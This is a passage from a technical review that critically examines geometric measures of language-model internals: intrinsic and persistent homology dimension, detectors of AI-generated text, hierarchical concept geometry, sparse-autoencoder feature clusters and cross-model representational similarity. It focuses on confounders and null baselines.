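The effect is harder to predict in a study that measured dimension within single documents. In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) used four models and 539 documents of 1,000 to 1,500 words. They estimated the dimension around each word from its neighbours among all the words in the same document, then averaged the estimates for each part of speech. They report that the dimension of function words rises and falls earlier than that of content words, and they relate this to how function words attach to the words around them.

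If "the" makes up 5 percent of such a document, it occurs about 60 times, while most nouns occur only a few times. The nearest neighbours of "the" may therefore be other copies of "the", while those of a noun are mostly different words. The number of copies is the same in every layer, so it cannot by itself make the estimated dimension rise or fall. But the copies of different words may move apart at different layers, which would change the estimates for those words at different layers. Reporting the fraction of nearest neighbours that are the same word, for each part of speech and layer, would help to distinguish this effect from the grammatical explanation.

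Vallisa and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish function words from content words using only geometric measurements. It was 87.8 percent accurate, compared with 59.3 percent when they shuffled each word's measurements. They conclude that the geometry encodes a word's grammatical role independently of the word's identity. However, function words are also the most repeated words in a document, and repetition affects the distances to neighbours. A classifier given only how often each word occurs in its document might do nearly as well, but the study does not include that comparison.

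Baroni and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments on sentence structure. Their coordinated and nested sentences end in verbs from the same list of 65, and so do their sentences with a relative clause in the middle or at the end. Each sample has 10,000 sentences, or about 150 per verb. TwoNN uses only two neighbours, so in both versions these should come from the same verb's cluster, at least until the clusters loosen. The number of different final words cannot explain why the nested sentences have higher dimension.

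One of Baroni and colleagues' additional comparisons is less well matched. "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" ends in a verb, while "The politicians that were waiting advised the potters" ends in a noun. They found a higher dimension for the first type and attributed it to the more difficult relative clause. But the result could also reflect a difference between verbs and nouns, or between a list of 65 verbs and a list of 44 professions in singular and plural.

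In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) removed most of the variation in the final word by cutting their excerpts at the end of a sentence, so nearly every point comes from a punctuation mark. They estimated a separate dimension for each of 2,000 excerpts from its 1,000 nearest neighbours in a fixed set of 15,000 others. In the middle layers of three models, 46 text features, most of them grammatical, accounted for 44 to 55 percent of the variation in dimension. Excerpts with more common nouns and longer words tended to have lower dimension, and in two of the models those with more pronouns tended to have higher dimension.

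Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues use a fixed reference set, so every excerpt has the same pool of possible neighbours, but clusters could still form by subject or genre. Their examples of low-dimensional text include the noun-heavy titles of medical papers. If the reference set contains a cluster of more than 1,000 such texts, the estimate describes variation among medical texts. If the cluster is smaller, the neighbours include other kinds of writing. Osman and colleagues likewise suggest that specialized texts may cluster more tightly than general ones. Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on the reference set and that grammar is correlated with topic and genre. Comparing noun-heavy and pronoun-heavy excerpts within a single genre would help separate these influences.

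## Persistent homology dimension as a predictor of generalization and machine authorship

Most estimators of dimension use the distances from a point to its nearest neighbours, but persistent homology dimension uses a tree that connects all the points. Researchers have tried to predict from this dimension how well a neural network will perform on new data and whether a machine wrote a text. Both predictions did well in the first experiments but failed in some cases when other researchers changed the conditions.

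### The length of a tree

A minimum spanning tree links all the points of a cloud with straight edges, using the smallest possible total length. With n points it has n − 1 edges. If the points spread evenly over a d-dimensional region, the typical distance between neighbours shrinks as n^(−1/d), so the total length grows roughly as

n × n^(−1/d) = n^(1 − 1/d).

On a plot of log length against log n, the slope is m = 1 − 1/d, which gives

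d = 1/(1 − m).

For example, suppose the tree has length 50 for 100 points and length 141 for 400 points from the same cloud. Four times as many points give about 2.83 times the length, which is 4^0.75, so the slope is 0.75 and the dimension is 4. Points on a line segment give a slope of 0 and a dimension of 1, because new points fall between the old ones and add almost no length.

The name comes from persistent homology, a method that links points closer together than some threshold and records how the shape changes as the threshold rises. At first every point is a separate piece. The thresholds at which pieces merge are the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree. Persistent homology also records loops and cavities, but this dimension doesn't depend on them.

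The persistent homology dimension of a set is the smallest exponent α for which the sum of the minimum spanning tree's edge lengths, each raised to the power α, stays below a fixed limit however many points are picked from the set. For n points spread over a square, the tree has about n edges of length about n^(−1/2). Their squared lengths add up to roughly a constant, so the dimension is 2. A finite set also has dimension 0 under this definition, so an estimate from real data describes the point cloud at the scale of the sample.

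### The path of the weights

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Together they give the position of the network in a space with up to millions of coordinates, and training moves it along a path. The generalization gap is the difference between a network's performance on its training examples and on new ones. In 2020, Umut Şimşekli and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the fractal dimension of the path limits this gap. Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, replaced it with the persistent homology dimension, which requires fewer conditions and is easier to estimate. If D is the dimension of the path and N is a large enough number of training examples, then with probability at least 1 − γ, the gap at every point of the path is at most

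2B √( [ (D + 1) log²(NL²) + log(7M/γ) ] / N ).

Here the loss, which measures the network's error on an example, lies between 0 and B, and L is the maximum rate at which it changes with the weights. If we leave out the term containing M and set B = L = 1, the limit with 50,000 training examples is about 0.17 for a dimension of 2 and 0.24 for a dimension of 5.

The main assumption uses M to limit how strongly the path may depend on the particular training examples. For any event concerning the losses and any event concerning where the path goes, the probability that both happen must be at most M times the product of their separate probabilities. If M is 1, the losses and the path are independent. But training uses the examples to choose the path, so M could be very large. The formula also gives only an upper bound on the gap, so a network with a higher bound can still have a smaller gap.

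To test whether dimension and gap are correlated, Birdal and colleagues trained four types of network on handwritten digits and small photographs. They varied the learning rate, which scales each adjustment of the weights, and the batch size, the number of examples used for each adjustment. They estimated the dimension from the last 200 positions on the path, or the last 1,000 for AlexNet, an image classifier. Networks with lower dimension tended to be more accurate on test images. For AlexNet, the rank correlation between dimension and gap was 0.93, 0.36 and 0.73 at three batch sizes.

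They calibrated the estimator on simulated random paths in 128 coordinates whose true dimension was between 1 and 2. Its estimates were slightly too high but closer than those from TwoNN. They also added the dimension of the most recent stretch of the training path to the training loss. A small image network trained this way did better on test images, especially at learning rates where it had trained poorly. This is the best evidence that dimension itself matters, but the penalty also changes the training steps in other ways, and they compared it only with ordinary training.

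### Holding the learning rate fixed

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*. They trained networks to predict house prices and to classify digits and photographs, using every combination of six learning rates and six batch sizes, and repeated the house-price and digit experiments ten times. They measured the distance between two positions on the path either directly from the weights or as the average difference in loss on the training examples.

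Using the distance between weights, the dimension of the training path had rank correlations of 0.45 to 0.85 with the generalization gap, which seems to confirm the original result. But on the classification tasks, the ratio of learning rate to batch size, both of which the researcher chooses before training, predicted the gap better than the path's geometry did, with a correlation of −0.95 to −0.98.

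This suggests a confounder, a third variable that influences two others and so makes them vary together. The learning rate affects how far the weights move at each step, which shapes the cloud of positions. It also affects which solution training finds, and therefore the gap. The following invented example has four runs at each of three learning rates.

| Learning rate | Dimension in the four runs | Gap in the same runs, in percentage points | Correlation at this learning rate |
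|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.9, 2.9, 3.1, 3.1 | 9, 11, 9, 11 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 2.4, 2.4, 2.6, 2.6 | 6, 8, 6, 8 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.9, 1.9, 2.1, 2.1 | 3, 5, 3, 5 | 0 |

Across all twelve runs, the correlation between dimension and gap is 0.90, but among runs with the same learning rate it is zero. A run with dimension 3.1 is as likely to have a gap of 9 as 11, so the dimension does not help predict the gap once the learning rate is known.

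Real data almost never give exactly zero, so Tan and colleagues used a conditional independence test, separately for each batch size:

1. Calculate how much the dimension reveals about the gap among runs with the same learning rate, and average this over the learning rates. The result is called the conditional mutual information.
2. Shuffle the dimensions among runs with the same learning rate. This breaks any direct link between dimension and gap but keeps the link that the learning rate creates.
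3. Repeat the shuffling many times and compare the original value with the shuffled ones, as in the surrogate test for time series.

For handwritten digits, the original value was not extreme at the 5 percent level in 20 of 24 tests, which covered two networks, two distances and six batch sizes. Tan and colleagues conclude that dimension and gap are conditionally independent in these cases. This conclusion is too strong because each test had only ten runs per learning rate and could easily have missed a moderate link.

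They also calculated partial correlations, using a regression to remove the learning rate's effect from each variable. For the larger digit network, with the loss-based distance, the partial correlation was positive at every batch size, falling from 0.82 at the smallest to 0.30 at the largest. The learning rate may therefore not explain all of the association in that network, unless the regression failed to remove its full effect.

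For house prices, most of the conditional tests found a link, but it was often negative, contrary to what Birdal and colleagues proposed. With the loss-based distance, the overall correlations were 0.78 and 0.67 for the two networks. After adjustment for the learning rate, the partial correlation was significantly negative in 7 of 12 cases and as low as −0.82, so networks with a higher dimension usually had a smaller gap.

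### Poor starting points and wider networks

Tan and colleagues found a second failure while keeping the learning rate and batch size constant, so confounding by the learning rate cannot explain it. They trained networks to memorize random labels, then trained the same networks on the correct labels. Networks trained this way learn their training examples but do worse on new ones than networks that start from random weights.

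The dimension should therefore have been higher for the networks with the bad start. It was higher for AlexNet, but lower for a network trained on digits and for another trained on photographs, with either distance. Tan and colleagues found no pattern from which a user could predict the result.

The dimension also failed to follow the generalization gap across networks of different widths. When computed from the distances between weights, it followed test accuracy instead. As the networks got wider, test accuracy fell and then recovered, while the gap changed steadily in one direction. This result is based on only three runs per width.

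These results don't contradict the theorem, because the gap can stay below its upper bound while moving in the opposite direction to the dimension. Tan and colleagues also suggest that the dependence between the path and the training data may sometimes dominate the bound, so that the dimension hardly affects it. The theorem also describes a continuous path, whereas real training visits a finite set of positions, which has dimension zero.

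Andreeva, Dupuis, Birdal, Şimşekli and colleagues (2024) accept this last objection in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*. They replace the dimension with the length of the tree, which is well defined for a finite set, and prove a similar bound for training in discrete steps. Tree length differs from the dimension because doubling every distance doubles the length but does not change the slope, which determines the dimension. Their bound still includes a term for how much the path depends on the training data, which they know of no way to compute.

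Their experiments favour tree length. When they varied only the batch size for an image transformer, using the loss-based distance, the rank correlation with the gap was 0.67 for tree length and −0.67 for the dimension. When they varied only the learning rate, both correlations were above 0.9. Neither comparison removes the confounder, because a high correlation when only the learning rate changes does not show that tree length adds any information beyond the learning rate. Their main experiments also start from weights that already fit the training data, so they do not test the networks that begin with random labels.

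Later work has mostly followed them. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that tree length also correlates well with the generalization gap in diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) calls fractal dimensions informative but "largely geometry-blind" and presents tree length as a refinement.

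A measure can predict the generalization gap as long as its relationship to the gap holds in the cases where someone uses it. To explain the gap, the dimension would have to be part of why one network generalizes better than another, so the relationship should persist when the learning rate is held constant or the starting point changes. Defenders of the dimension can still claim that it often ranks networks of one design correctly across a range of learning rates and batch sizes, without any test data, but on the classification tasks, learning rate and batch size alone rank them better and require no computation. The theorem is valid where its assumptions hold, but it does not explain the correlations.

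### The dimension of a text

In *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023), Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues used the same dimension to detect machine-written text. They ran each text of roughly 300 tokens through RoBERTa, a small language model, and measured the dimension of the cloud formed by the text's token activations. As Domenichelli and colleagues point out, this describes variation within one text. It differs from the local dimension around a single activation in a cloud of activations from many texts, which others have used to detect false answers.

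With so few points, the original algorithm was unstable and sometimes returned a negative dimension. Tulchinskii and colleagues therefore chose eight sample sizes, from 40 tokens to the whole text, and drew seven random subsets of each size. They took the median tree length for each size, fitted a line, and averaged the slopes from three repetitions. The theorem behind the growth rate assumes independent points, but the tokens of a text depend on one another.

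The average dimension of human-written text was 9.5 for Wikipedia articles, 9.2 for Reddit stories and 9.6 for answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The average for machine-written text was about 1.5 lower. This gap corresponds to a small difference in tree length. Going from 40 tokens to 320 multiplies the length by 6.35 if the dimension is 9 and by 6.06 if it is 7.5, a difference of about 5 percent.

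The human and machine texts had the same subjects, because the models continued the openings of real articles or answered the same questions. A difference in subject therefore cannot explain the result. To use it as a detector, Tulchinskii and colleagues set a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of human texts:

| Generator | Machine texts detected | After automatic paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
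| GPT-2 | 25.2% | 27.6% |
| OPT | 28.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.0% | 41.2% |

The detector missed most machine texts, but in 2023 this was a good result for a method that used no information about which model had written the text. For GPT-3.5, a detector from OpenAI found 30 percent of the machine texts and the commercial detector GPTZero found 7 percent. The maximum-likelihood estimator found 46.7 percent, so the tree was not essential, although paraphrasing reduced that figure to 33.3 percent.

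The dimension also transferred well between the three sources. A threshold learned on Reddit was 85.5 percent accurate on a Wikipedia set with equal numbers of human and machine texts. A RoBERTa classifier trained on the same Reddit texts was almost perfect on Reddit but did worse than guessing on Wikipedia, with 38.8 percent accuracy.

### Language, length, genre and embedding model

Even in the original study, the dimension of human text varied by language. With a multilingual version of RoBERTa, it was about 9 for most European languages, 10 for Italian and Spanish, and 7 for Chinese and Japanese. *Counter Turing Test (CT²)* (Kavathekar, Rani and colleagues, 2024) reports averages of 6.97 and 6.78 for Hindi articles from two news sites. A threshold of 8.5 would be reasonable for English but would label the average Hindi article as machine-written.

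Recalibrating for Hindi helps with some models but not others. On the first news site, the average dimension was 7.00 for GPT-4 and 6.88 for GPT-3.5, close to the average for human journalists. Google's Bard and two small Gemma models had averages between 3.0 and 3.6. The dimension can detect text from these models, which write weaker Hindi, but it does not detect machine authorship in general.

Text length mainly affects how reliable the estimate is. If a few tokens in a small sample happen to lie very close together, the tree is unusually short at that sample size and the slope changes. The resulting errors can be very large. Tulchinskii and colleagues obtained a dimension of 31 for a two-sentence machine text and 5.6 for a single human sentence. In *Short-PHD*, Wei, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that with 50 tokens, a human text had a higher dimension than a machine text only about 65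 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Text length alone does not explain the original finding, however. In the same data, Wei and colleagues counted an average of 153 tokens for human stories and 276 for machine-written ones, but 461 for human Wikipedia texts and 165 for machine-written ones. The human texts had the higher dimension in both cases, by 1.3 for stories and 1.8 for Wikipedia texts.

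They also found that putting the same unrelated passage in front of every text partly fixes the problem with short texts. This makes the cloud larger and raised the figure from about 65 percent to around 80 percent. The estimate then describes the text together with the added passage, which is acceptable for a detector but not for a measurement of the text itself.

Genre affects the estimated dimension about as much as authorship does. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva et al., 2025) reports averages of 7.5 to 8 for scientific and technical writing, 8 to 9 for news and encyclopedias, and 9 to 10.5 for fiction and opinion. The team, which overlaps with the 2023 team, notes that these results contradict the earlier claim of stability across genres, which rested on three sources and no scientific text. A scientist's abstract can therefore have the same dimension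 as a machine-written encyclopedia article.

Repetition probably accounts for much of this. Pedashenko and colleagues found that the dimension rises with the variety of words and falls when sentences share words. It hardly changed when they removed the meaning of a text but kept its pattern of repetition. This fits Osman and colleagues' finding that copies of the same word form clusters, since a repeated word adds a point close to an existing one and barely lengthens the tree. Scientific writing repeats its technical terms whether a person or a machine wrote it.

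The embedding model, which turns the text into activations, also affects the measured dimension. Tulchinskii and colleagues got lower dimensions from smaller models. Pedashenko and colleagues found that estimates from Gemma and Qwen agree closely with each other and less well with those from RoBERTa, though the genres ranked in nearly the same order with all three. A threshold set with one model therefore cannot be used with another. Pedashenko and colleagues also discarded about a third of their 261,758 texts because they were too short or gave unstable or extreme estimates, which a teacher checking essays could not do.

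### When machine text has the higher dimension

Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues (2024), in *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?*, estimated the dimension on many public collections of human and machine text. In some, such as a set of chatbot answers, the human texts had the higher average, as expected. In others the order was reversed:

| Collection | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| HC3 (chatbot answers) | 8.76 | 7.38 |
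| GhostBuster | 9.84 | 9.76 |
| GPT-2 outputs | 9.23 | 10.27 |
| M4 | 7.26 | 8.59 |
| OutFox (school essays) | 8.96 | 11.48 |

On the school essays, a detector that flags low-dimensional text as machine-written would mostly flag the students' work. One possible cause is that the model chose its words more randomly. Tulchinskii and colleagues had warned that this gives generated text a higher dimension than human text, so the detector needs recalibration. The students' age may also contribute, since Pedashenko and colleagues found average dimensions of 9.5 for elementary versions of a set of English texts and 12.5 for advanced versions.

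Defenders can still claim that the dimension separates human from machine text when language, genre, length and embedding model are the same and the generator resembles those used for calibration. They can also claim that it adds information to other detectors. Pedashenko and colleagues found almost no correlation between the dimension and how well a language model predicts the text, after controlling for length. But the generators in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and Pedashenko and colleagues note that the difference in dimension between human and machine text is smaller for newer models.

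The dimension does not explain what makes a text human, and a threshold on it can have very different error rates for different groups of writers. Tulchinskii and colleagues set one threshold on Wikipedia introductions, where it wrongly flagged 26.8 percent of the human texts as machine-written. The same threshold wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of essays by native English speakers and 26 percent of essays by non-native speakers. The OpenAI and GPTZero detectors flagged the non-native speakers' essays at about twice that rate.

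## Geometric patterns of concepts that random vectors also show

Researchers also use angles and shapes to describe how a network arranges concepts. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, reported that language models place categories such as mammals, birds and fish at the corners of a simple shape, and that general and specific concepts meet at right angles. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, obtained similar shapes and angles from random lists of words and from untrained vectors.

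### Why concepts should meet at right angles

The last layer of a language model turns the text so far into a vector λ, and every token y has a fixed output vector γ(y). The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)), where the dot is the inner product. Adding a vector v to λ therefore changes the log-odds of token y₁ against token y₀ by v · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)), whatever the text.

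Park and colleagues look for an "animal" vector that makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else. It must not favour "dog" over "cat", so it must have the same inner product with both. By the same reasoning, its inner product has one value for all animal words and a lower value for all other words, and a suitable choice of origin sets the lower value to zero. The animal vector is therefore perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for any bird word and any mammal word. Park and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the mammal vector is the animal vector plus a vector perpendicular to it.

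A category with several members, such as mammals, birds and fish, can be represented as a polytope, a flat-sided shape with the members' vectors as its corners. If a model can make fish more likely without changing the relative odds of mammals and birds, the three vectors cannot lie on one line, so they form a triangle. Four such members form a tetrahedron. These shapes, in which no corner lies in the flat space through the others, are called simplices.

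Angles, like the participation ratio, depend on a choice of coordinates that the model's behaviour does not settle. Park and colleagues choose coordinates by whitening, which subtracts the average output vector and rescales the cloud so that its variance is 1 in every direction:

g(y) = C^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average of γ),

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. When they skipped the rescaling, the right angles disappeared. Whitening may still be a sensible choice for other reasons. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), for example, reports that a method for finding interpretable features in output vectors found no meaningful ones without it.

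### 957 concepts from a dictionary

Park and colleagues took their concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Each concept consists of all the words below one entry, so "dog" belongs to both "mammal" and "animal". Their main model, Gemma-2B, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and output vectors with 2,048 coordinates. They kept 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts with at least 50 words in that vocabulary.

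Each concept's vector was estimated with a form of linear discriminant analysis. If m is the average of the concept's whitened word vectors g(y) and S is their covariance matrix, the concept vector ℓ points along S⁻¹m. This direction separates the concept's words from other words while keeping the projections of the concept's words close together. ℓ is scaled so that the concept's words have an average score of 1, where the score of a word y is g(y) · ℓ / |ℓ|².

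When a concept's vector was fitted to 70 percent of its words, the remaining words scored close to 1 and random words scored close to 0. The cosine between a parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors was also close to 0, as the theory predicts. Results for Llama 3 were largely similar.

Park and colleagues also calculated the effect of adding a concept vector to λ. A vector of length 1 pointing from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed those of reptile words against mammal words by an average of only −0.06. But the changes for individual reptile-mammal pairs had a standard deviation of 1.2. Whitening alone gives the difference between two random words an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.4 along any direction of length 1, so a random direction would change the reptile-mammal log-odds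 about as little. Whitening alone does not explain the large effect on animal and plant words, but Park and colleagues calculated that effect with the same words they had used to define the vector.

### Random words, opposites and untrained vectors

Golechha and colleagues ran Park and colleagues' code on three kinds of material that should not show the predicted geometry:

- Five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each. One contained "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".
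- Lists of emotion words, including opposites such as joy and sadness.
- The original animal categories, with random vectors in place of the trained output vectors.

The plots looked much like the originals. Both the nonsense categories and the animal categories with untrained vectors showed right angles and formed simplices. Words for joy were scattered around zero on the sadness axis, although Golechha and colleagues expected opposites to have negative values there. They concluded that the published patterns are a trivial result of whitening and the large number of coordinates.

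Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular. If both have length 1 in d dimensions, the space can be rotated so that one lies along the first axis, and their cosine is then the other vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and are equally large on average, so each averages 1/d. The cosine has mean 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is 1/√d, which is 0.022 for 2,048 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096.

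Whitening pushes vectors toward this state even if they did not start there. Golechha and colleagues treat two cases. In the first, there are no more tokens than coordinates. Put the k token vectors in the columns of a matrix X and leave aside the subtraction of the average, so that C = XXᵀ/k. The inner products of the whitened vectors are the entries of

XᵀC⁻¹X = k Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X,

with a pseudo-inverse if k is less than d. For linearly independent vectors this is k times the identity matrix, so every pair of tokens is exactly perpendicular, whatever the model has learned.

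Any invented hierarchy then satisfies the theory. Golechha and colleagues use six tokens, a to f, and call the first three "bleggs" and only the first a "lant". Suppose the token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and a concept's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors. The blegg vector is then (a + b + c)/3. Its inner products with a and with itself are both 1/3, so it is perpendicular to "lant" minus "blegg". Their post uses sums instead of averages, which would make the inner product −2 instead of 0. Subtracting the average token vector first, as Park and colleagues do, changes the cosine between any two of the six tokens from 0 to −0.2, but the blegg vector stays perpendicular to the difference.

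The second case, with more tokens than coordinates, is the realistic one. 256,000 vectors in 2,048 dimensions cannot all be perpendicular, but Golechha and colleagues argue from random vectors that most pairs will be nearly so. More exactly, for vectors of equal length centred on the origin, the average squared cosine over all pairs is 1 divided by the participation ratio. Whitening makes all the eigenvalues equal, which raises the participation ratio to d and lowers the average squared cosine to 1/d, the same as for random vectors. But this is an average over about 33 billion pairs of tokens, so related words such as "dog" and "cat" can still lie close together.

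A few random points almost always form a simplex. Three form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane. Golechha and colleagues point out that the polytope of a few concepts has no volume in a space of 2,048 dimensions, so another random vector has essentially no chance of falling inside it. They estimate that this would become likely only with more than 10³⁰⁰ categories.

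The fitting procedure also makes the words used to fit a concept cluster neatly in a plot, even if they have nothing in common. Finding a vector that gives 100 chosen words exactly the same score means solving 100 equations with 2,048 unknowns, which is nearly always possible. A commenter on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* made a related objection to the original plot of animals and mammals, arguing that the mammal words had helped to define both axes and so were bound to score high on both.

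### The reply and the new controls

Park replied on the forum LessWrong that the sadness plot did not test the theory, because Golechha and colleagues had never estimated a vector for joy. Using their word lists, he found a cosine of 0.68 between sadness and sadness minus joy. The right angle they had described would give a cosine near 0, so this example fails. He also found a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, which is ten times the standard deviation for random vectors. The two concepts are therefore more alike than chance would make them, perhaps because both are emotions.

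Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the revised paper includes them. The main control randomly reassigns the output vectors to different words. This preserves the vectors, the number of words in each concept and which concepts contain which others, but removes any link between the vectors and the words' meanings.

| Pattern | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors |
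|---|---|---|
| Score of words not used for fitting | Close to 1 | Close to 0 |
| Cosine between related concepts such as mammal and bird | Clearly positive | Close to 0 |
| Cosine between parent and child minus parent, using all words | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| The same cosine, using a separate random 70% of each concept's words | Close to 0 | About −0.2 |

The first two rows show that not all of these results are trivial. A vector fitted to some animal words also identifies other animal words, and related categories have similar vectors. Neither is true of shuffled vectors, even though they have the same number of dimensions and the same whitening.

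The right angle between parent and child concepts is harder to defend, because it also appears with shuffled vectors when all the words are used. Park and colleagues explain why in an appendix. A parent concept contains all of its child's words, so the blegg calculation applies to any nested lists of words.

They also replaced each parent with a random concept. The cosine was then far from 0, which they took as a sign that high-dimensional geometry alone does not produce the right angle. But random vectors should not give 0 here. For a parent p and a child c of equal length with cosine ρ between them, the cosine between p and c − p is

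−√((1 − ρ)/2),

which is −0.71 if p and c are perpendicular. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) gives this formula. A strongly negative value for a random parent is therefore what high-dimensional geometry predicts. The random parent does not contain the child's words, so this control says nothing about nested lists.

In the last row, Park and colleagues drew a separate 70 percent sample for each concept, so a child's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. Sampling this way produces a cosine of about −0.2 by itself. They call that value highly nontrivial in so many dimensions, and it is about nine standard deviations from 0 for random vectors. But for concept vectors that are simple averages of unrelated words, the expected cosine is about −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child and −0.19 if it has three times as many.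 It is negative because the parent's sample overlaps completely with itself but only partly with the child's. This effect doesn't arise for real concepts because their words have something in common that hardly depends on which words one draws.

The control therefore shows again that concepts have stable vectors, but not that the hierarchy causes the right angles. Suppose mammals, kitchen tools and metals have perpendicular vectors of equal length, and an invented parent contains all three. The parent's vector is their average, and by the blegg calculation it is perpendicular to each child minus the parent. Drawing separate samples would barely change this, because each child's vector is stable. A more demanding control would build such invented parents from real categories. If these parents gave cosines just as close to 0, the right angles would reflect only that words of the same kind cluster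 together.

Park and colleagues did not run a shuffled control for the polytopes. Park defended the polytopes by arguing that the theory also predicts that a category's words should gather at its corner of the simplex, though he acknowledged that in practice they are slightly dispersed. The simplex itself is not evidence for the theory, but the prediction about words can fail, so it is worth testing on words left out of the fitting.

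### Two later tests of the hierarchy

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation for the right angles. They found that the rate at which two words appear near each other in text falls roughly exponentially with their distance in the WordNet hierarchy. They then built artificial word vectors from this decline alone, without training a language model. The cosine between the parent vector and the child vector minus the parent vector was again close to 0, though not exactly 0, and it moved well away from 0 when they shuffled the parents.

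The theory also predicts that the directions of greatest variance separate broad categories first, such as plants from animals, and then narrower ones, such as birds from fish. Both simple word embeddings and Gemma's output vectors followed this pattern much better than vectors with shuffled labels. Whitening and dimension alone therefore don't explain the hierarchy, but ordinary word statistics may. If they do, the hierarchy isn't evidence that the model has a special mechanism for representing hierarchies.

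The right angles do not seem to hold for every kind of concept. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* applied Park and colleagues' estimator to 120 pairs of mathematical concepts, using whitened activations from two reasoning models. The cosine was −0.67 to −0.68 for true parents and −0.70 for random ones, which is close to what this measure would give if the concept vectors were perpendicular. These activations were for whole texts, whereas the original claim was about output vectors for single words, so the result limits the claim's scope without refuting it.

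### Clusters of sparse-autoencoder features

Some geometric structure in activations is far from random. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each one represents a single concept. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Geometry of Concepts* whether features that are active in the same texts also point in similar directions.

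They recorded which of about 16,000 features from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B were active in the same stretches of 256 tokens, across 50,000 documents. They grouped the features by how often they were active together, and separately by the cosines between their directions. The two groupings agreed more than they did after random relabelling, by 954 standard deviations. A classifier could also predict a feature's group from its direction, beating its accuracy on random directions by 74 standard deviations. One group was mostly active on code and mathematics, and the rest on other English text.

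This rules out chance, but both baselines are easy to beat. Random relabelling keeps the group sizes but removes every connection between direction and activity. Random directions keep only the number of features, their length and the number of dimensions. Neither preserves a connection that the autoencoder may create by itself. An activation that points along one direction also has a large component along similar directions, so similar features may tend to be active together whatever they represent. The 954 standard deviations measure how certain the agreement is rather than how strong it is, because with 16,000 features even a weak relationship can be many standard deviations from chance.

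A better baseline would be an autoencoder that takes the same activations as input but has not learned its directions. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) built such baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by fixing either the directions or the activity patterns at random values. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90 and 0.72. Repeating the grouping experiment with fixed random directions would show how much agreement arises without learned features.

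Li and colleagues used a stricter baseline to measure how tightly the features cluster overall. They chose a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance as the features, so uneven variance alone could not account for a difference. The features were more clustered than the Gaussian, especially in the middle layers. However, they estimated the features' entropy from nearest-neighbour distances in 100 dimensions and calculated the Gaussian's entropy from a formula, so any error in the estimator counts as clustering. Applying the same estimator to samples from the Gaussian would largely remove this problem.

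Sparse autoencoders do not always produce such clusters. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined 4,608 features in 1,152 dimensions from a model of gene activity in single cells. Plots of the features' directions showed no structure, and features from the same module were barely more aligned than features from different modules. The average cosine between features was 0.0007, but this alone would not rule out clusters, because a few tight groups would hardly affect an average over more than ten million pairs.

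## Similarity scores between models before and after null calibration

Researchers also use geometry to test whether two models arrange the same inputs similarly. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used such comparisons to argue that neural networks are converging on the same representation of the world. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that unrelated models can score well on some of these measures, and that bigger models tend to score higher. After they corrected for this, part of the evidence for convergence mostly disappeared, while another part hardly changed.

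### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks trained with different objectives and on different data, even different kinds of data, converge toward a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and texts are like those shadows, and a good enough model of either should recover the world behind both. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because few representations work for many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. If they are right, larger models should also make up fewer facts.

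For their main evidence, Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through vision models and the images' captions through language models, then compared the two sets of points. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the images. But the highest score was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. They left open whether this score indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

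### Two kinds of score

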